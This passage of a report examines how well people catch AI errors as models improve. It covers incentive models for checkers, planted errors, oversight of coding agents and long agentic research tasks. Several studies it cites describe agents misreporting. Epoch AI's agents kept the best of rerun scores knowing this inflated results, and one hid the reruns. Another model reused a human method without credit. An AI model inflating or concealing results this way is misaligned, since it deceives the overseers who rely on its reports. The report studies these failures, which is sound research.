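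Users can't easily detect a model's doubt themselves. Asking the same question twice misses many errors because models often repeat them, as *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found on visual tasks. When models had to click on the right place, they repeated 64% to 83% of their errors on a second attempt. Comparing two of GPT-6.1's own answers exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while comparing its answers with a different model's exposed 14. But the second model also disagreed with more of the correct answers. When both methods accepted the same share of answers, repeating the question caught 6 errors and using a second model caught 9.

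A model's uncertainty may also be too low in the middle of a long answer for it to flag an error. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared models with up to 14 billion parameters against stronger ones. Larger models' answers started better but got worse faster. After a fabrication, a model's uncertainty returned to normal within one token (a word or part of one), while the raised risk of further errors lasted up to 23 times longer. These models are small by 2026 standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on a leading one. AA-Omniscience consists of short factual questions, so Argon's 4% doesn't show that Argon would flag a doubtful step in a 40-page report.

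### Errors outside the checker's knowledge

People check an answer against what they already know. If they know little about the subject, they can check only whether the answer is clear and consistent, and in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made wrong answers clearer and more consistent. The problem grows as people delegate work they couldn't do themselves, like the tasks that participants in *Atria Dawn* called infeasible without AI.

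*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people and AI models chains of reasoning with planted flaws, and both found omissions the hardest to detect. A contradiction is visible on the page, but noticing an omission takes some idea of what should be there. An AI judge with a generic instruction caught 31% of the omissions. Given a list of the kinds of flaw to look for, it caught 79%, with no more false alarms. The list made little difference to how well it caught contradictions and invented facts.

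Newer models can omit more key facts than older ones. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released alongside GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on one of the question-answering tests in Artificial Analysis' coding index because it was more likely to omit key facts.

The errors that remain may also cluster where checkers are weakest. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions about evolving science and questions that required updating a probability with new evidence, such as the chance that someone carries a gene. Models from different developers also chose the same wrong answers on the hardest questions, so a doctor who asked a second AI might have received the same mistake twice. The second camp, which expects losses to move to harder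 work, seems right here about where errors end up. But when errors are this rare, the total loss can be small unless each one does a lot of damage.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have measured how often, and how quickly, people find the errors when successive generations of a model do the same tasks. Wen and colleagues come closest, but they compared a model before and after one stage of training. Zhou and colleagues followed several generations, but only up to 2023.

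Such an experiment would need tasks with ground truth and checkers who do that kind of work professionally. The checkers would judge outputs from, say, a 2023, a 2025 and a late 2026 model without knowing which model produced them. They would take as long as they liked, and the researchers would record the time. The errors should be ones the models made themselves, because a planted error may be easier or harder to spot than a real one. Comparing only the tasks that every model got wrong would show whether errors have become harder to spot. Comparing all the wrong outputs would also include the effect of newer models failing on a different set of tasks, which matters to someone deciding how long to check.

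This is harder to test with better models because they make fewer errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the one in Wen and colleagues' programs, where the share of errors people missed rose from 30% to 48%, researchers would need about 115 wrong outputs from each model generation. If the newest model is wrong on 5% of tasks, they would have to run and score about 2,300 tasks to get that many. They would also have to show people the same proportion of wrong outputs from each model, because people may pay less attention when errors are rare.

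### Making errors easier to find

Developers can also make errors easier to find than they were in older models, for instance by linking each figure to its source, as in Lijo's example.

A source helps only if it exists and a person or program checks it. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could read the passage but still accepted invented evidence under time pressure. A program can check in seconds whether a quotation appears in a document or a court case exists, but not whether the source supports the argument. Some tests now penalize invented material directly. Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of legal tasks that compares every document an AI produces with the source files and gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, however well it meets the other criteria.

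Tests can make errors in software easy to find if they are thorough enough. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a student had time to write. The errors were exposed by the benchmark's tests, which people had written without a time limit and which averaged 34 per problem. So a programmer who asks an AI for code would do better to keep a large set of independent tests than to write a few new ones each time.

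Developers can also train models to decline more often. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes rewarding small models for a fallback response, with the reward set at 0.4 in one run. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the model does best by answering only when it is more than 40% sure. The paper compares this with a method that rewards both correct answers and accurate statements of confidence. On one mathematics test, that method mostly improved the match between confidence and results during training, but accuracy peaked early and then fell.

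A sign of doubt is useful only if it singles out the answers likely to be wrong. In a survey of 1,503 Americans, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) found that 70% already believed generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred guidance on checking the results. A warning on every answer doesn't help people decide which answers to check first.

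## Do people keep checking once errors are rare?

Links to sources and thorough tests make errors easier to find, but only for someone who looks. Most of the calculations so far assumed a checker who works out how long to look and then does it. Research on automation gives reasons to doubt that people do this. In a 1983 paper that *Flow-by-Flow* cites, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks that suit them least, which are watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in unfamiliar ways. Later studies documented complacency among operators and automation bias, a tendency to accept whatever the machine suggests.

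People may check less because their attention drifts or because the reward for checking no longer justifies the effort. Drifting attention calls for better-designed work, while too little reward is a problem of incentives. More reliable AI could make both problems worse.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people take less care when the AI is better. He paid 181 professional recruiters their usual hourly rates, plus up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided whether each applicant was good enough at maths to interview. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so every decision had a right answer.

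He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. They knew their AI's accuracy and got feedback on the first 12 applications. The next table covers the other 32 applications and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figure for each AI is the average for recruiters without one plus that AI's estimated effect.

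| Recruiter's AI | Followed its advice | Time per application | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 s | 72.3% | 7.1 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 s | 75.4% | 7.4 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 s | 74.4% | 7.2 |
| Almost perfect | 85% | 19 s | 84.8% | 7.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate AI, a large and statistically clear difference. Dell'Acqua concludes that they also judged better, based on a score out of 10 that gives more credit for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones (p is about 0.05). The share of correct judgments differed by one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p is about 0.5).

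The recruiters with the 85% AI had not obviously stopped paying attention, either. They spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so most of the difference in time came from the weaker AI slowing people down. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time instead of 74%. In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, Collins asks whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel. In this case it would have been, because the recruiters lost more by overriding good advice than they gained by catching bad advice. In this report's terms, they delegated too little, like the hurricane forecasters.

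Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI was confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight, partly because they overrated their own judgement. A study that measures only effort therefore can't show that people trust an AI too much.

### Why paying for accuracy stops working

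An employer who wants people to check can try paying them for correct results, but checking changes the result only when the AI is wrong. Perfect checking raises the chance of a correct result by 10 percentage points if the AI is wrong on 10% of tasks, and by only one point if it is wrong on 1%. To get the same effort at the lower error rate, the employer has to offer a reward ten times larger. The worker collects that reward on nearly every task, including all those the AI got right without help, so the wage bill also grows about tenfold.

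Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that if pay rises linearly with the number of correct results and workers are risk-neutral, the expected payment needed to sustain any given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/q.

An example shows the scale. Suppose a worker can choose an effort e between 0 and 1. Effort e catches an AI error with probability e and costs the worker e²/2. If the worker earns w for each correct result, the expected gain is

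w × (1 − q × (1 − e)) − e²/2

The worker's best effort is e = w × q, where w is the pay per correct result and q is the AI's error rate. At that point, a little more effort costs as much as it earns. To get an effort of 0.8, which catches 80% of errors, the employer must set w at 0.8/q. That is 8 units when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 80 units when it is wrong 1% of the time. The effort costs the worker only 0.32 units in both cases.

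Yin and colleagues also consider more complex payment rules, such as spot checks on some results, a bonus for high overall accuracy, or payment for agreeing with other workers. As long as pay depends only on which results were correct, the payment needed still grows without limit as q falls. Their lower bound for these rules grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, so the payment may rise more slowly than in the example.

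The first of two important assumptions here is that workers can't pay fines. If a worker on a fixed wage lost 80 units for every missed error, they would also choose an effort of 0.8 at q = 1%, and a wage of about half a unit per task would cover their effort and expected fines. Court sanctions on lawyers work somewhat like this, with a large penalty for a rare failure. But a fine worth more than 150 tasks' pay is hard to impose on an ordinary employee, and at q = 0.1% it would have to be ten times larger to produce the same effort.

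The theorem's limit also holds the number of tasks fixed as errors become rarer. An employer who judges work in large batches can do better. A batch of 1/q tasks contains one AI error on average, and in the example a bonus paid only for a perfect batch would sustain the same effort for 0.8 units per task, however small q is. But at q = 0.1% a batch is 1,000 tasks, and the employer needs to know the right answer to all of them, in which case they would hardly need the worker.

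According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon expect some firms to limit or delay their use of advanced AI, some to rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, and some to prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. They also find that oversight costs less when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people know where to look for errors. People lack that guidance when the boundary of the AI's competence is jagged and unfamiliar.

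Firms may also stop asking for careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models an AI that makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful work always succeeds and takes the worker 10 units of effort, while minimal work succeeds 80% of the time and takes 6. A success is worth 100 to the firm.

- Without AI, careful work costs 4 units more than minimal work and raises the chance of success by 20 points, so the firm must pay 4/0.2 = 20 per success to get it. The firm keeps 80. It would keep only 74 by paying a flat 6 for minimal work, so it pays for care.
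- AI cuts the effort to 9 for careful work and 2 for minimal work. The firm must now pay 7/0.2 = 35 for care, which leaves it 65. Paying a flat 2 for minimal work leaves it 78, so it switches.

The firm ends up 2 units worse off than before AI, the worker loses a surplus of 10, and one task in five now fails. Fahn and colleagues show that this can happen even if both would prefer to go back to working without AI, because each worker gains by adopting it on their own. Their argument assumes that AI helps less with careful work, which may not hold as models improve.

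### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that avoids paying for what the AI gets right. On a small share ρ of tasks, the employer first confirms the right answer, then deliberately gives the worker a wrong AI output. The worker earns a bonus b for each planted error they correct. They know the bonus and how often planted errors occur, but not which tasks contain one.

In the example, effort e now brings an expected bonus of ρ × b × e and still costs e²/2, so the best effort is e = ρ × b, which does not depend on the AI's error rate. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 16 units, the worker chooses an effort of 0.8, and the employer pays an average bonus of 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.64 units per task.

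| AI's error rate (q) | Average pay per task for an effort of 0.8, paying for accuracy | Average bonus per task for the same effort, with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 80 | 0.64 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 0.64 |

The employer can still afford to pay for effort when errors are rare, but that effort prevents less damage. At an effort of 0.8, the worker prevents 0.8 × q × c of damage per task, where q is the error rate and c is the cost of an escaped error. A bonus of 0.64 is therefore worth paying only if q × c is more than 0.8. This requires an escaped error to cost more than 80 units at an error rate of 1%, and more than 800 at 0.1%. Workers also spend time on planted tasks, which the employer has already answered.

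The biggest limit of planting errors is that somebody has to know the right answers. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering correct AI outputs or reusing real AI mistakes that people have caught before. Altering outputs is easy to do in bulk, but the errors may not look natural. Because both methods rely on errors someone already knows about, they can keep people alert to known kinds of failure but can't train or reward anyone to find a new kind. The pool of past mistakes will also go out of date if newer models' remaining errors are subtler.

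In that paper, Yin and colleagues tested the remedy only in simulations on survey and protein data, in which workers behaved as the model assumes. Their method, which also chooses which items to send to workers, cost 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for equally precise estimates.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tried bonuses on real people. They asked 180 people to sort up to 30 blurred images into 16 categories within five minutes. For each image, participants saw an AI's answer and its level of confidence, and chose whether to accept the answer or classify the image themselves. The researchers divided participants into three groups of 60:

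- The first group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it.
- The second earned 3 pence for a correct answer and 3 pence more if they had chosen to classify the image themselves.
- The third earned 3 pence for a correct answer and 6 pence more for classifying it themselves, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

| | Accuracy pay only | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI was unsure |
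|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

Both bonuses had a large effect on whether people accepted the AI's answer. Some of that effect was not real, because people claimed to classify an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway. Holstein and colleagues measured this at 45% in the group with a bonus on every image, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% without a bonus. Several participants said they did it for the money.

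The gains in accuracy are less convincing. Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant, but the targeted bonus improved accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations overall and by 0.25 on the images where people tend to beat the AI. With groups of 60, both improvements would be well within chance on an ordinary test. The small p-values seem to come from how the paper weights its observations. The targeted group also finished fewer images, so it got roughly 15 right in the five minutes, compared with 16 for the group with no bonus. The extra thought was worthwhile here only if a wrong answer did more harm than an unfinished one.

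The targeted bonus also works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors. The AA-Omniscience results showed that some leading models often guess when they should decline, and a bonus aimed at low-confidence answers would direct people away from those errors.

### How people supervise coding agents

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from coding agents, because the software records each time a person approves or stops an action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it acts, but users can approve everything in advance. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did so in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

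Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), which suggests that they were following the work. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

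The figures fit that reading but don't prove it. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start, and those who were unhappy with it may have stopped before then. The Decoder, a news site, took the results to mean that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often, which is a fair description of a rise from 5% to 9%. Most importantly, Anthropic counted interruptions but not the errors that people should have stopped and didn't.

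Users also let the agent work for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so growing trust probably explains some of it. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of how well people check individual steps. Researchers had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

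Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to make human checking look bad. The testers had nothing of their own at risk and didn't know that the study was about dangerous commands. People may read more carefully when the agent could delete their own files. Still, the testers caught only one in seven clearly dangerous commands, and even three times that rate would leave most of them approved.

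When people catch so few dangerous commands, the requests are hardly worth reading. Suppose it takes 5 seconds to read a command, and a dangerous one destroys ten hours of work. For someone who always recognises danger, reading saves time overall if more than one command in 7,200 is dangerous. For someone who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, the threshold rises to about one in 1,000, and for someone who catches 5%, to one in 360. Better models should make dangerous commands rarer, which would make this kind of check even less worthwhile.

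The same announcement contains a more encouraging comparison. Users approve 97% of requests to carry out single actions, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% doesn't show carelessness by itself, and the contrast suggests that people haven't stopped supervising. They often object when they are asked once, about the whole task, and can judge the answer by what they want.

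That helps with errors visible in a plan, such as a misunderstood request, but does little for errors that arise while the agent carries out a sensible plan, like the wrong programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Reviewing plans probably lowers q by catching misunderstandings early, but leaves the remaining errors as hard to find as before.

### Losing the skill to check

Someone who stops doing the work may also lose the ability to check it, which would raise the finding time, κ, even if the errors themselves stayed the same. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, models this for professionals such as radiologists and software developers. In his model, people keep their skill only if they work through a minimum share of cases themselves instead of approving the AI's result:

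h = γ / (φ × q + γ)

Here h is that minimum share. The formula assumes that skill fades at a rate γ (gamma) on cases people merely approve, and grows at a rate φ (phi) on cases they work through, but only when the AI got those cases wrong. Skill holds steady when φ × q × h equals γ × (1 − h), and solving for h gives the formula.

If skill fades and grows at equal rates (γ = φ), the formula becomes 1/(1 + q), where q is the AI's error rate. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, people have to work through 91% of cases themselves to stay competent. If it is wrong 1% of the time, they have to work through 99%. Bauer calls this the reliability paradox. His own estimates, which use slightly different rates of skill loss and growth, are 75% for software development, assuming an AI failure rate of 30%, and 92% for radiology, assuming 10%.

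Taken literally, the result would rule out most of the benefit of AI, because a radiologist who reads 92% of scans in full saves little time. But it assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. If they learned equally from every case they worked through, φ would apply to all of those cases, and the share read in full would be γ/(φ + γ), or 50% when the rates are equal, whatever the AI's error rate. The actual share is probably somewhere in between, since a person can practise on cases the AI gets right but learns less from them about how it fails. Planting errors would lower the share a little. If 5% of cases contained a planted error and the AI was wrong on 1% of the rest, the share in Bauer's formula would drop from 99% to 94%.

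Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, and his figures are calibrations of a model rather than measurements of anyone's skill. The best-known evidence he cites for skill loss is an observational study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). After doctors had used AI to help spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 procedures. Other researchers have disputed whether the AI caused the fall, and the journal has published a correction to the paper.

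If the fall is real, it matters most where people still have to do the work unaided, such as when the system is down, and less to a patient whose doctor always has AI that works well. The worry for the loss from delegation is that κ could rise over the years because checkers become less able. Comparing two models on one day with the same people would miss that change.

### When not checking is right

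Once the error rate is below Lijo's threshold, q†, not checking is the best policy, so a fall in checking shows over-trust only if the error rate is still above that threshold. Passengers in driverless taxis don't watch the road, for example, and the recruiters with the 85% AI would have done better to check less.

*Flow-by-Flow* answers that where mistakes can do severe harm, what counts is the total number of serious failures, which rises if use grows faster than the error rate falls. That is true, but it doesn't make any single check more worthwhile, and people who delegate more have presumably gained more from it. The total matters when damage grows faster than the number of errors. A court can deal with a few invented citations a month, but a thousand might overwhelm the staff who have to look them up. Many copies of one model making the same mistake on the same day could also do more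 harm than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

A stronger objection is that a person who never checks cannot tell whether the error rate is still below the threshold. The rate can change when the developer replaces the model or when the user moves to harder tasks, and Vafa and colleagues found that people are poor at predicting where a model will fail. A user who stops checking because errors have become rare behaves the same way as one who stops because they overestimate the AI, and neither sees any errors.

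Checking a random sample of results can tell the two apart. A person who delegates 20 tasks a month would need about a year and a half to collect the 352 error-free results required in Lijo's example, and a new model would probably have replaced the old one by then. A company that delegates 10,000 tasks a month needs to check only about 3.5% of one month's results for each new model, and could share the findings with everyone who uses the model.

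Sampling also avoids part of the incentive problem, because a few people can check results as their main job instead of every user looking for errors they rarely find. Those people still need an incentive to check carefully, which planted errors could provide, and a reliable way to establish the right answer. If they have both, most users could sensibly leave most results unchecked. If even a thorough check can't establish the right answer, the sampled results may be wrong even when the checkers find no errors.

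## What changes when agents do long work with no quick test?

Checking a sample of results helps only if someone can establish the right answers. For short jobs somebody usually can, by looking up a court case or adding up a column again. But AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps on their own, now work for hours or days on research projects and large software changes. This work often has no known answer, and no program can mark it. An early mistake in a long project can spoil more of the later steps, and without a test the checker can't tell when to stop looking for mistakes.

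### One mistake and the steps after it

Suppose an agent makes an uncaught error on 1% of its steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That is only one error on average, but later steps build on it. An agent that picks the wrong dataset at step 30 spends the other 70 steps analysing it. If everything from the first error onwards is unsound, the average number of spoilt steps in a project of n steps is

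spoilt steps = n − (1 − (1 − p)^n) × (1 − p)/p

Here p is the chance of an uncaught error on each step.

| Chance of error per step | Steps in the project | Chance of at least one error | Average spoilt steps | Share of the project spoilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 1% | 100 | 63% | 37 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10% | 5 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 37% |

A model that makes a tenth as many errors cuts the spoilt share of a 100-step project from 37% to 5%. If people respond by giving it 1,000-step projects, the share returns to 37%, and each project contains about seventy times as much spoilt work as the same model's 100-step projects.

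The formula is pessimistic, because agents sometimes fix their own errors and not every step depends on earlier ones. But errors do spread this way. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' text output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the models.

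The result in that write-up would look plausible, and a reader could find the error only by going back to the settings. Someone who had run the experiment by hand would remember choosing the limit, but a checker who receives only the result has to work out which choices the agent made and why. Errors therefore probably take longer to find as the number of choices grows.

### Why a clean check proves little

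When a checker finds nothing wrong with a report, either the report is sound or the checker can't see its errors. Suppose half of all long reports of a certain kind contain a serious error. If a day's check finds 80% of such errors, a report that passes still has a 17% chance of containing one. If the check finds only 20%, the chance is 44%. The checker can't tell which applies without ground truth to measure how many errors the check misses. The finding time (κ) is then also unknown, so a careful checker can't use Lijo's rule for when to stop.

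Experts disagree about work with no quick test even when they review the same document. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

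Agents do much better on long work when a program can score it. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark whose designers deleted the main contribution from the code of 48 computer science papers. Agents had five hours to write something better than the deleted code, and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48. In a Prime Intellect project, agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and get a score after every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list it among the projects that report agents beating a human baseline. Length alone therefore doesn't explain why agents fail at open-ended work.

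### Cheap to do, slow to check

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of automating a task as falling exponentially as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result changes slowly, because people have limited time and feedback is delayed. They call the distance between what agents can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap", and in their model it widens as automation gets cheaper.

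The two costs divide work into four zones. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| | People can afford to check | People can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone (code with thorough tests) | Runaway risk zone (a long research report on an open question) |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone (repairing a burst pipe) | Pure tacit zone (judging whether two founders will get on) |

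In the runaway risk zone, a firm can gain by using results that nobody has checked, because part of the harm falls on other people. Huang and colleagues describe the same problem between a worker and an employer, and here it extends to a whole economy. Catalini and colleagues predict that measured output will rise while hidden mistakes accumulate. They also expect a shortage of people who can check the agents' work, because agents will take over the junior work that would have trained future experts.

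These predictions depend on human checking staying slow. Even if it does, a wider gap need not mean bigger losses. As with the ten-hour tasks earlier, delegating stays as worthwhile as before if the error rate stays the same and checking time and damage grow no faster than the task, unless people skip a check because it takes 20 hours instead of 2. The result therefore depends on how checking time grows compared with the value of the work. Catalini and colleagues argue this point from human limits and don't measure it.

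Human checking also isn't slow for all work, because people can reuse the criteria they write. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Cognition. Open-source developers spent more than 40 hours on each task, partly to define what they would accept. Spread over 1,000 attempts, 40 hours is 2.4 minutes per attempt. A company that gives agents the same kind of job every day can likewise spread out the time it takes to build a check, but someone who commissions a single study can't.

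Catalini and colleagues' assumption therefore fits one-off work much better than repeated work. They also don't treat the cost of checking as permanently fixed, since they urge firms and governments to invest in ground truth and in tools for observing agents. Their model leaves open how much of the checking AI can take over, though they warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

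### Twenty edits to one document

Editing a document is a common task that usually has no quick test. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) scores it without a reference answer by asking a model to make a change and then, in a fresh session, to undo it. For example, one instruction was to split a charity's accounts into a file for each type of expense, and the next was to merge the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original document.

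Laban and colleagues repeated this with ten pairs of edits in a row, or 20 interactions, on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. For each field they wrote a program that compares the final document with the original by meaning, so 0.2 kg of butter counts the same as 200 g but 800 g does not. They tested 19 models, and the table shows the average share of each document that survived for six of them.

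| Model | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions | Runs with a severe failure by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38% |

The three strongest models in the test lost an average of 25% of the content. About 80% of the total loss came from severe failures, in which a single pair of edits lost at least 10 points. Between these failures, the documents often came back almost perfect, so someone who looked closely at the first two or three edits could easily conclude that checking was unnecessary.

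A short trial can also mislead people who are choosing between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after 2 interactions but were 16 points apart after 20.

Severe failures also cluster in particular documents. GPT-5.4 failed severely in the first pair of edits in 13.9% of runs. If each pair had independently carried that risk, 78% of runs would have had a severe failure after ten pairs, but only 55% did. As with the similar pattern in METR's tasks, people may be able to learn by trial which kinds of document are safe to delegate.

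Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. The treasurer of the sports club could spot 20 missing entries by counting the rows, but would have to check the amounts against the receipts to find 20 altered ones. This suggests that the strongest models' errors are harder to notice, although Laban and colleagues didn't ask people to look for them.

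The test is harsher than most office work in one way, because nobody looked at the document between edits. Agents also now use better software than the models had in this test. When Laban and colleagues gave four models tools to read and write files and run code, the scores fell (from 71.5% to 68.3% for GPT-5.4), but they describe the set-up as basic.

Progress on this test was also fast. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Newer models presumably do better, but nobody seems to have published results for them. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved the files almost perfectly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98%, the level that Laban and colleagues call ready for delegation, in only 11 of the 52 fields.

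### Agents as researchers

Open-ended research is the hardest case, because even the standard for a good result is a matter of judgment. To get reliable grades, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent questions from two unpublished AI papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade its attempts. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate computing budget for each paper. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

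The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Both papers still got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. Most of those asked had expected the agents to get stuck on technical problems, which didn't happen.

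Most of the damage came from early choices. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small or artificial datasets, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. One then concluded from a handful of failed signals that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Work of this kind can be technically clean after the tenth hour and still have little value.

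The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers, and in fifteen rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded to these warnings by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the approach.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had answered the same question in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. But both graders were confident, and nearly all the same problems appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software.

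Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. They credit Sol's method with 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for a slowdown it caused. Fable 5's method brought no useful improvement, and Owen's full report (2026), which has the same title, puts its gain at 2% of the human method's.

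The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both agents had rerun nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores, although they had recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. If scores on identical runs have a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in passing and Sol didn't mention them. Owen and Bye say the researchers had to check every result, which reduces the value of delegating the work.

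Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, so Epoch AI could no longer test whether they would have invented the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it, but it still fell short of the original.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by their agents, which tended to abandon attractive claims in favour of negative results. The difference from Epoch AI's agents may come from the goal, since those agents had to beat a score and Kirgis's had to write a convincing paper. If so, a target score is a good test only when someone other than the agent reruns the evaluation.

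### Code that passes its tests

Software usually comes with tests, but they cover only part of what makes a change acceptable. METR (2026) studied changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, scored by automatic tests. The Decoder reports that four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 of the AI's changes. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. The reasons, according to a summary on daily.dev, included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failures of core functionality.

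The size of this gap matters to anyone who takes a passed test as proof. Suppose 50% of passing changes have a serious problem but a developer thinks only 10% do, and a problem takes 30 minutes to find on average. By Lijo's formula for over-trust, the misjudgement adds about 72 minutes to the loss on each change, provided the damage from a missed problem, measured in time, exceeds the repair time by at least five hours.

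The agents had no chance to revise their changes after feedback, as a human developer would, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of better work. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The FrontierCode benchmark tests newer models on much the same question. Its tasks have blocking criteria, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it, and a change that fails any of them scores zero.

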